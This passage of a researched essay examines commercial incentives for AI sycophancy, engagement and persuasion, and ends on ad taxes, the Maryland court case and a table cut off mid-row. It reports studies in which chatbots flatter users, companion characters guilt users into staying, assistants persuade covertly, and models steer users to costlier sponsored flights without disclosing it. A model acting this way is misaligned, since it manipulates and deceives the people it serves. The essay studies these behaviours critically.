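Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn something from the chatbot and discount its flattery. Participants who used the baseline version gave more accurate answers to questions that had a correct one. Flattery distorts a user's judgement only to the extent that she doesn't expect it. Suppose she expects a chatbot to rate every business plan two points too high on a ten-point scale. If her plan deserves a 5 and the chatbot gives it a 7, she infers a 5 and isn't misled. If a new version adds three points instead of two, she sees an 8 and infers a 6, which is one point too high.

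The same discounting could hurt a company that stops flattering its users. If its chatbot starts giving honest scores, a user who still subtracts two points for flattery will read a 5 as a 3 and think worse of a decent plan. Until users adjust, the honest chatbot will seem harsher than its competitors, even if nobody gains from the flattery.

### Are companies supplying more of it?

To see what the market offers, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same sixty opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the more flattering version. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has not trended upward since 2024.

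Participants also did not prefer the more sycophantic version. They rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and slightly less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot in a later task, although that difference could be due to chance. Using GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o raised the share who wanted the same chatbot again by about 5 percentage points. A company that wanted these participants to return would therefore gain more from improving its model than from making it more sycophantic.

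The experiment didn't test a version less sycophantic than the baseline, so it can't show whether people would have preferred one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the amount of validation users like best. If so, the trend could be flat even though the market rewards flattery, because companies that had already found the most profitable level would have no reason to increase it and would lose customers by reducing it.

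The test of 102 models also used single replies, without the memory of past conversations that many chatbots now have. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user. Placing the profile directly before the question made models 7 percentage points more likely to agree when they should have objected. Products could therefore become more sycophantic as they learn more about their users, even if the underlying models don't.

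### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Subject | Versions compared | Which one people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Approving, disapproving | Approving |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal problems | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging | Sycophantic (54.6%) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Personal topics or politics | Five levels from cold to warm | Moderately warm |
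| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly economic decisions | Typical, more sycophantic | Typical, by a little |

Much of the disagreement about what users want comes from studies comparing different levels of sycophancy. In live chats, Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do with a much harsher one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a baseline close to commercial models with a more flattering alternative. In both studies, people preferred the option closer to today's commercial models.

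The choice of comparison chatbot may also explain some of the difference in harm. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, so they can't say whether the first made people less willing to apologise or the second made them more willing. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in an additional experiment with 1,099 people, using conflict scenarios. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These measures differ from willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that the harm is smaller when the alternative is neutral.

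The subject probably matters too. Someone deciding how to invest $100 has little pride at stake and may earn more by listening, whereas a person describing a quarrel with her sister wants to think well of herself and gives the chatbot only her side. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the chatbot also brought people together on moral decisions, but those involved matters such as sharing money with a stranger. They accept that flattery could do more harm where people's identity is involved.

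Cheng's participants only reported whether they would return. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a random 1% of participants got the chatbot they asked for. Real consequences usually make answers more honest, but here the only consequence was a few minutes with a different chatbot. Neither experiment asked anyone to pay.

Long use could reduce the effect of flattery on decisions without reducing its appeal. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together after the baseline chat than less frequent users did, as one would expect if experience teaches people to discount flattery. However, frequent users may also differ in other ways. Ibrahim's participants still valued the sycophantic chatbot after three weeks.

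### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps sell a relationship, so attachment is part of the product. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate users in 200 conversations on each of six apps. Each conversation had four rounds of messages with a character, followed by a goodbye from the simulated user. The researchers classed a reply as manipulative if it used guilt, curiosity or pressure to delay the user's exit.

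| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let users leave without pressing them to stay. But how an app earns money doesn't explain all of the variation, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising and Chai had the lowest rate of the five. The audit also doesn't show whether a company asked for replies that press users to stay, whether the characters learned them from training on engagement, or whether they were imitating clingy characters in fiction.

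De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each talked with a chatbot for fifteen minutes, said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
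|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint of something more to say kept people longest and provoked no measurable backlash. It worked through curiosity, and people who received it didn't expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than those who got a neutral goodbye. The clinging and coercive replies also delayed people, who often answered out of annoyance or politeness, but made them much keener to quit. A company that tracked both engagement and cancellations would therefore learn to keep the hint and drop the clinging and coercive replies.

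De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies to goodbyes increased engagement up to 14-fold, but from a very low starting point. In the three sets of conversations they checked, between 11.5% and 23% included a goodbye. If 37.4% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, and such a reply adds about 40 seconds (the average in the experiment, weighted by how common each tactic was), the tactics add only roughly two to four seconds per conversation. They would matter much more if they also brought people back the next day, which the experiments didn't measure.

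### Leaderboards

A public ranking can reward a pleasing style even if paying customers don't. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that AI companies can use for publicity.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how strongly the answers in 12,759 of these comparisons supported the user. The winning answer was more supportive in 28% of cases, less supportive in 20%, and equally supportive in the rest. When the answers differed in supportiveness, the more supportive one won about 59% of the time. Some of this preference is reasonable, because a user who makes a correct claim deserves agreement. But the preference was stronger when users made a moral or interpersonal claim that was wrong. In those cases, the winning answer was more supportive 23 percentage points more often than it was less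 supportive.

The preference did not appear in another dataset, which collected judgments from five countries to study differences in values. The corresponding gap there was −2 points. Voters may behave differently when picking a favourite than when asked to think about values. The Arena votes also can't isolate the effect of agreement, because the two answers usually come from different models and differ in many other ways.

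Companies can strengthen a ranking's influence by choosing what to submit. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes Singh and colleagues' finding that some companies privately tested many versions on Chatbot Arena and published only the best performer. If a company submits ten equally good versions, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best will score about 15 points above their true level. If the versions differ in how agreeable they are, publishing only the top scorer will tend to favor an agreeable one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) adds that Chatbot Arena tells companies when testing begins and which alias their model has, which could help anyone trying to manipulate the votes.

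Conlon and Schwardmann found that models haven't become more sycophantic since 2024, which suggests that rankings don't push companies strongly toward agreement. But Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, so companies may be competing to sound friendly more than to agree. In one of Cheng's experiments, a warmer style didn't change how much a reply affected people's judgement, so friendliness alone may be fairly harmless. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research in which training a model to be warm also made it less accurate and more sycophantic.

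### Where the commercial pull is strongest

Companion apps have the clearest incentive to pursue engagement, since their users come for attachment and at least one manipulative tactic holds attention without an obvious penalty. But these apps earn a very small share of the industry's revenue, and a tactic that is profitable for a companion app like PolyBuzz gives a company that sells coding agents no reason to change its research.

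Whether people want flattery from a general assistant depends on the question and the person. A subscriber might want a frank answer about her mortgage but not about her marriage. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions about ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. Many users found the praise irritating and wrote instructions to suppress it, while some who were isolated or dealing with trauma sought affirmation. A company can serve both groups by letting users choose a style or by having the chatbot infer one. That would please more customers than a single compromise style, but it would also give the most flattery to the people who depend on it most.

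These experiments give little reason to expect a similar incentive to flatter in AI sold to businesses, which supplies most of Anthropic's revenue and a large share of OpenAI's. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, many of whom could earn money by deciding well, found AI slightly less useful when it flattered them more. An employer has even less reason to pay for flattery, because the compliments go to the employee and the employer pays for any mistakes the chatbot fails to point out. But employees often help choose the tools they use, and an employer who relies on their satisfaction ratings could buy flattery by accident.

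## Does persuasive ability come from commercial investment or from general progress?

Acemoglu's model treats useful work and engagement as separate technologies, so a company improves one mainly by putting scientists on it. Persuasion may not be separate from useful work in this way. To change someone's mind, a model has to know the subject, follow what the person says and answer objections clearly, and it needs the same skills to explain a medical result or a tax form. If persuasion improves whenever models improve, it will improve even if nobody pays for research on it. Moving scientists from persuasion to useful work might then barely reduce models' persuasive ability, and could even increase it.

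A rough equation separates the possible sources:

$$\text{persuasive effect}=c+a\log_{10}C+T+I$$

A model's persuasive ability can come from the computing used in pre-training, from post-training, or from the operator's instructions to the finished model. If most of it comes from pre-training computing, persuasion is a by-product of general progress. If most of it comes from post-training, it depends on what companies choose to reward, which revenue can influence. Instructions cost almost nothing, so a company can use them to make a model more persuasive without doing any research.

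### Scale, training and instructions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, estimated all of these effects in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues. In the average condition, opinion moved 9.4 points more than it did without a persuasive conversation.

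| Change | Extra movement in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Newer rather than older post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, Llama 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

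The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed in their post-training. The first row's estimate implies that a developer would need about 160 times as much pre-training computation to gain 3.5 points. That estimate is uncertain for the best models, because among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

The GPT-4o result doesn't show that OpenAI invested in persuasion. The newer version dates from March 27, 2025, so it is probably the sycophantic March update. Training it to win users' approval may have unintentionally made it more persuasive, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to tell.

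Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply will move someone's opinion. As in Chai's app, users saw only the highest-scoring of several candidate replies, here at least 12. Commercial models gained less from this selection, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no measurable difference.

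AI was most persuasive when it made a large number of factual claims. Tailoring arguments to each person, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than a point in every version the researchers tried. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

Many of those claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its newer post-training lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, while the reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by only 2.2. But false claims don't seem to persuade people because they are false. A large Llama model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A company might therefore be able to penalise false claims without losing much persuasive power.

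### The price of a persuasive model

With the reward model, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters moved opinion by about 9 points instead of 6, making it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. If each of the 56,283 training conversations took nine minutes and participants earned £12 an hour, the data cost about £100,000. A political party or a large retailer could afford that, and a company with its own customers could collect similar data from ordinary use.

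The system still depended partly on a big developer, because its reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI could refuse to serve customers who want to build persuasive systems. But open models have improved a great deal since 2025, and those customers could probably now use one to score replies instead.

Cheap post-training makes it harder to attribute persuasive ability to the revenue of large AI companies. If a small organisation can use it to make an ordinary model considerably more persuasive, persuasive AI will exist even if no major developer works on persuasion. Large developers still matter because they have the users.

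### Champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether commercial models with no extra training could out-persuade skilled people. The researchers told models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to argue using facts. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

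| Persuader | How much further AI moved opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards but did not become measurably more persuasive.

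The models' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write short replies at a human pace, the models were as persuasive as the coached debaters. These limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, that number predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong.

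This is good evidence that general progress makes models more persuasive. Programmers and office workers pay for models that can quickly recall and write down a lot of relevant information, so developers would have built these models even if they had never thought about persuasion.

AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type, though, and might have done better in person.

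In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation is therefore more useful for getting an immediate donation or sale than for winning a vote a year later.

### Persuasion in everyday use

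All of these participants agreed to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people choose the subject themselves. They gave 3,160 American voters an assistant built to resemble ChatGPT. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

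The covert campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of attitudes, the covert campaign had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

The covert assistant had few chances to mention basic income, although the researchers had picked a subject that can come up whenever people discuss work or money. After five weeks it had raised the subject with only a third of its users. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share reached 60% by the end of the study. The covert messages were also weak, with a typical conversation containing 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open version.

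Timing explains part of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations, or four times the covert effect instead of ten times.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues gives little support to the idea that a company would persuade people more by keeping them talking longer. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would offer. The third with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but changed their minds no more than that group did.

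Users of the covert assistant rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, by about 0.11 standard deviations in each case, though they sent about as many messages as before. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its assistant argue more openly, and would probably lose more users. The experiment changed only the assistant's instructions, so it can't show what a company could achieve by training a model for covert persuasion.

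### Steering shoppers

Advertisers have more opportunities to persuade chatbot users than political campaigns do, because users ask about purchases far more often than about politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. OpenAI estimates that about a fifth of questions to ChatGPT have direct commercial intent. Someone who asks which laptop to buy has already raised the subject and wants a recommendation.

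In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular readers of e-books each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers made a random fifth of the books "sponsored." Some participants used a search page with sponsored books at the top, and others used a chatbot. The detection score in the table is the share of each participant's guesses about promoted books that were right, averaged across participants. Those who noticed no bias scored zero.

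| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to a chatbot had little effect on sponsored choices by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade, with no other change, more than doubled them. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between five models from different companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2. We would expect this if persuasiveness comes with general ability, although each company might also have trained for it.

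The chatbots often promoted sponsored books by playing down the others, adding warnings to them and describing them only briefly. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did this more, though the researchers didn't vary the tactics experimentally.

Labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. They may still hurt the seller, because Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which disclosing an ad made people trust the AI less. Hidden ads avoid that loss of trust. According to a summary in *LLMAdBench* (2026), the 179 participants in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) often failed to recognise personalised ads inside a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed ads.

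Persuasion changed which book people picked without making them value it more. When offered $1 instead of the book, about a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. If shopping chatbots in general only move sales from one seller to another, sponsors may pay heavily for something that adds little to the economy, as in Rachel's model of advertising. But books are cheap and easy to like. It might be harder for a chatbot to sell someone the wrong car, and doing so would cause more harm.

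### When the sponsor and the user want different things

A random sponsored book may suit the reader well. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the conflict between sponsor and user explicit. They asked 23 models to recommend one of two flights, where the sponsor's flight cost almost twice as much. The instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsors but left the decision to them.

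Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Claude 4.5 Opus had the lowest rate of these four, but in another test it failed to disclose sponsorship 98% of the time. When the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended it in 71% of trials.

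Models that sell equally well when told to sell can therefore differ greatly in how readily they put a sponsor first. Much of their ability to sell seems to come from general progress, while a developer's post-training choices affect their willingness to favor a sponsor. If so, commercial incentives may have more effect on how companies use persuasive ability than on whether they develop it.

Users have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of the flight experiment on twelve models and tested short requests that a user could add. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average for ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. But a user has to suspect a problem before trying this, and most of Salvi's participants didn't suspect one.

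An ad can also influence a model that hasn't been told to promote anything. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a study in which researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave 12 models medical cases written by doctors. Placing a labelled drug ad before the case raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. In a sample of written answers, the models mentioned the ad only 30% of the time. The ads mostly shifted choices among suitable treatments and did not clearly increase recommendations of poor ones. To keep its promise that ads don't influence answers, OpenAI may therefore need to keep ads out of the text that the answering model reads, as well as avoid telling it to sell.

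This weakens the case for moving researchers as a way to reduce persuasion. Suppose a company gave up the 2.3 points that a reward model added to Llama. By the pooled estimate of the effect of scale, it would regain them after a roughly 30-fold increase in pre-training computation, which it might undertake to improve programming. If the harm comes from general ability and a paragraph of instructions, the chatbot could still recommend the expensive flight even after Acemoglu's planner had moved all the scientists to useful work.

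### Has advertising paid for persuasion research?

At Meta, it almost certainly has. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisers' text so that more people click. Advertisers had often tried several texts with the same picture and audience, so Meta knew which text had won more clicks. It trained a reward model on those pairs, and then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to maximise the average of

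$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\text{KL}-\alpha\,\text{length}(y)$$

Here $x$ is the original ad, $y$ is the rewritten ad, and $r$ is the reward model's score. KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and the last term penalizes long ads. The weights $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the two penalties.

In a ten-week test with about 35,000 American advertisers, those who had Meta's ad-writing model, AdLlama, got 6.7% more clicks per view than those whose model was trained only to imitate good ads. Meta gets nearly all its revenue from advertising, so advertising effectively paid for this work. The work also counts as persuasion, since it aims to get more people to click. But AdLlama writes short ads for advertisers to approve and doesn't argue with anyone. It is also a small model, so it probably took few resources from Meta's other research.

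There is no public evidence that revenue from ads in chatbots has paid for research to make conversation more persuasive. OpenAI built a model to choose and place ads, which is a different task. Universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran most of the experiments in this section to measure a risk. The institute doesn't share most transcripts from its 2026 study, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. A company doing such research for profit would have even less reason to publish, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence of what companies do privately.

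Tools for putting ads in chatbot answers are appearing. *LLMAdBench* describes PILA, a program that rewrites a finished answer to include a sponsor's product without changing the underlying model. With a tool like this, a company could add persuasion to its product without changing its main post-training.

### What the laboratories test

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of its most serious risks. An early version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, listed persuasion alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI graded each risk from low to critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of capability and leaves out persuasion.

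OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. The framework no longer commits OpenAI to testing for persuasion, though the company may still do so. OpenAI made the change nine months before it announced ads in ChatGPT, but no public evidence connects the two decisions.

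Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts." In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) said it was testing models for this, including Gemini 3 Pro, and called the capability level exploratory. Version 3.1 of the framework still lists harmful manipulation, alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

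Google's category is meant for severe harm, and a chatbot that steers travellers to a more expensive flight probably falls well short of that. Ordinary commercial persuasion needs a different kind of test. The Mount Sinai researchers recommend asking a model the same question with and without promotional material and comparing the answers. Wu and colleagues ran only 100 trials for each combination of model and setting, so a developer could repeat such a test before every release.

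## Which policies could redirect AI development, and would they work?

A government that wants fewer researchers working on engagement can make that work less profitable or other work more profitable. It can also ban particular designs, which may protect users without changing what researchers work on. Acemoglu's two-technology model shows how large a tax on profits would be needed to shift research, given the markups and the harm.

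### The right size for a charge

Suppose that the government takes a share $t$ of the profit from each engagement machine. Scientists then divide themselves between the two fields until

$$\eta_1 N_1^{\delta}\,\pi_1=(1-t)\,\eta_2 N_2^{\delta}\,\pi_2$$

As before, relative profit varies with $n^{-1/\sigma}$ and path dependence multiplies the return by $n^{\delta}$. Solving for the new technology ratio gives

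$$\frac{n_t}{n_{EQ}}=(1-t)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\delta\sigma}}$$

The distortion formula has the same exponent, so the charge corrects the market when $1-t$ equals the bracketed term in that formula. Acemoglu doesn't calculate this charge, but it follows from his equilibrium condition.

In the worked example, where engagement has a harm of 0.10, the right charge on engagement is 10% if it has the same markup as useful work. The charge rises to 40% if engagement has a markup of 1 and useful work has a markup of 0.5. If those markups are reversed, the government should subsidise engagement by 35% despite the harm.

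The best charge doesn't depend on the elasticity $\sigma$ or path dependence $\delta$. If research responds weakly, a given charge moves fewer scientists, but fewer also need to move. The government therefore doesn't need to know how readily researchers change fields. It does need to know the markups and the harm, which nobody has measured for AI engagement. Acemoglu's estimates would imply charges of 7% on automation, 13% on dirty energy and 50% on medical cures. A government seems unlikely to take half the profit from cancer drugs on the grounds that prevention has lower margins.

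### Taxing revenue, taxing harm

A tax on profits is easy to avoid. Acemoglu and Johnson want to tax advertising revenue because multinational companies can report their profits in countries with low taxes. But a revenue tax at rate $r$ takes a larger share of profit than $r$. If prices stay the same, the share is

$$r\times\frac{1+\mu}{\mu}$$

A revenue tax takes a larger share of profit from low-margin sellers, whereas in Acemoglu's model high-margin sellers attract too much research. If a company spends $1 delivering an ad and sells it for $2, a 10% revenue tax takes 20 cents of its $1 profit, or 20%. If it could charge only $1.50, the tax would take 15 cents of its 50-cent profit, or 30%.

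The tax may also raise prices. In the model, the threat of imitators keeps prices down. If the imitators owe the tax too, all the companies can charge more, and advertisers end up paying part of the tax.

The textbook remedy for harm is to tax it, as a carbon tax does. Acemoglu argues that this may not be enough when policy also affects what people invent. A tax on harm makes companies use a damaging technology less, but higher margins can still draw scientists into improving it, and scientists still ignore how their discoveries help later inventors. In the worked example with both harm and unequal markups, a 10% tax covering only the harm would leave engagement about three times as advanced, relative to useful work, as the planner wants. He warns that a carbon tax without support for clean research would slow the energy transition and raise its short-run cost. He leaves open how far taxes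 and research policy can replace each other.

Neither approach does much about persuasive ability that comes from general progress in AI. To address that, a government would have to target how companies use the ability.

### A 50% tax on digital advertising

Acemoglu and Johnson propose a flat 50% tax on a company's annual digital advertising revenue above $500 million. Other income, such as subscriptions and pay-per-view, would be exempt. The tax would start with revenue earned in the United States, and they hope other rich democracies would follow. They want the tax to make companies give up advertising as a business model, not to raise money or trim the number of ads. They compare the task to the decades-long campaign that cut smoking among American adults from 45% to about 11%.

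Acemoglu and Johnson propose a 50% tax on ad revenue above $500 million a year. If a company's prices are twice its costs (a markup of 1), half of each dollar of sales is profit, so the tax would take all the profit above the threshold unless prices rose. They set the threshold low because smaller social media companies can do the same damage as large ones. The economist Paul Romer has proposed a similar tax that starts at $5 billion and rises in steps, mainly to shrink the largest platforms. ChatGPT's ads were bringing in $2 billion a year before the holidays. If all of it came from the United States, OpenAI would owe $750 million under Acemoglu and Johnson's plan and nothing under Romer's.

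This tax makes attention less valuable to the company that holds it, which weakens the influence of ad revenue on research. Its effect on AI would be very uneven. Meta and Google would have to rethink most of their business, while Anthropic would pay nothing. OpenAI earns so little of its revenue from ads that the tax would barely affect its research budget today.

The better argument for taxing chatbot ads now is that it would change what companies expect to earn. OpenAI is aiming for $100 billion of ad revenue by 2030. If its managers believed that the government would take nearly half of that, they would find research on selling through conversation much less attractive, and the company would not spend four years accumulating the data and skills that make further research easier. A tax introduced in 2030 would have to work against that head start. But managers will respond only if they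 think the tax will survive the next election and the courts.

Nobody has observed an advertising tax changing what companies research. The closest evidence comes from cars, where higher fuel prices, including tax, shifted patents toward electric and hybrid engines. This supports the idea that a tax could redirect research, but car makers had an obvious alternative to develop, and a company with a billion users who don't pay may not have one.

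Companies could also reclassify their income. If OpenAI took a commission on each hotel booking instead of charging for ads, it could argue that it was a travel agent rather than an advertiser, but it would have just as strong an incentive to steer the customer. To work, a law would have to count payments for recommendations as advertising. Such a law would still miss most companion apps, which earn far less than the threshold.

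### Maryland's tax in court

Maryland passed the first American tax on digital advertising in 2021. According to AP's *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026), the rate was 2.5% for companies with more than $100 million of worldwide revenue and rose to 10% for those with $15 billion or more. The state expected about $250 million a year, which it planned to spend on schools.

Maryland's ad tax was unlikely to redirect research. The state has just under 2% of the American population, so even the top rate would take less than 0.2% of a typical company's American ad revenue. The tax's history is more useful as evidence of the legal obstacles such a policy faces.

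On August 14, 2026, the Maryland Tax Court ruled against the state in cases that Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock brought over its digital advertising tax, and ordered refunds. The decision, *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026), relies partly on the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that stops states from taxing online commerce if they don't generally tax similar commerce offline. Maryland has no statewide tax on newspaper ads, billboards or television commercials. The state argued that digital advertising is a distinct business, and during the case its tax office began to describe the tax as covering ads that are "programmatic" and "visual." But the court found little difference between digital ads and print or billboard ads, at least for now, AP reports. A state might have a better case for taxing ads that converse with customers, because billboards can't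 do that.

The court also found that the tax violated the Constitution's commerce and due process clauses. Alston & Bird's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Advertising Gross Revenues Tax* (2026) explains that one problem was that the rate depended on a company's global revenue rather than its activity in Maryland. The law also exempted news organisations and broadcasters. PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026) reports that in one of the three decisions, the court held that the news exemption violated the First Amendment.

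Maryland appealed in September, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026). Avalara (2026) reports that the state had collected about $535.5 million by the end of July and left it unspent during the litigation. The case could also affect other states. Illinois, Utah and Washington had all passed similar laws within the past year, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026). A California bill to tax programmatic advertising failed in 2026, according to CalTax's *Court Strikes Down Maryland's Digital Advertising Tax* (2026).

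Acemoglu and Johnson's plan would avoid several of these problems. The Internet Tax Freedom Act restricts states and local governments, so it would not stop Congress from passing a national tax. Their rate doesn't depend on worldwide revenue, and they would tax news outlets such as the *New York Times* like everyone else. A state could get around the Act by taxing all advertising, in print as well as online, but a tax meant to influence chatbots would then also fall on local newspapers.

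Congress could also ban chatbot advertising to minors, as Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would do. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The bill would eliminate advertising revenue from minors and leave the rest of the business unchanged. OpenAI has said that it doesn't show ads to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, so the immediate effect on ChatGPT might be small. But a ban would prevent OpenAI from reversing that policy and would bind competitors that have made no such promise. It would also depend on predicting ages correctly, and a company that earns advertising revenue from adults has some reason to overestimate users' ages.

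### Rules on design

Governments have gone further in regulating how chatbots behave than in taxing what they earn.

| Rule | What it covers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
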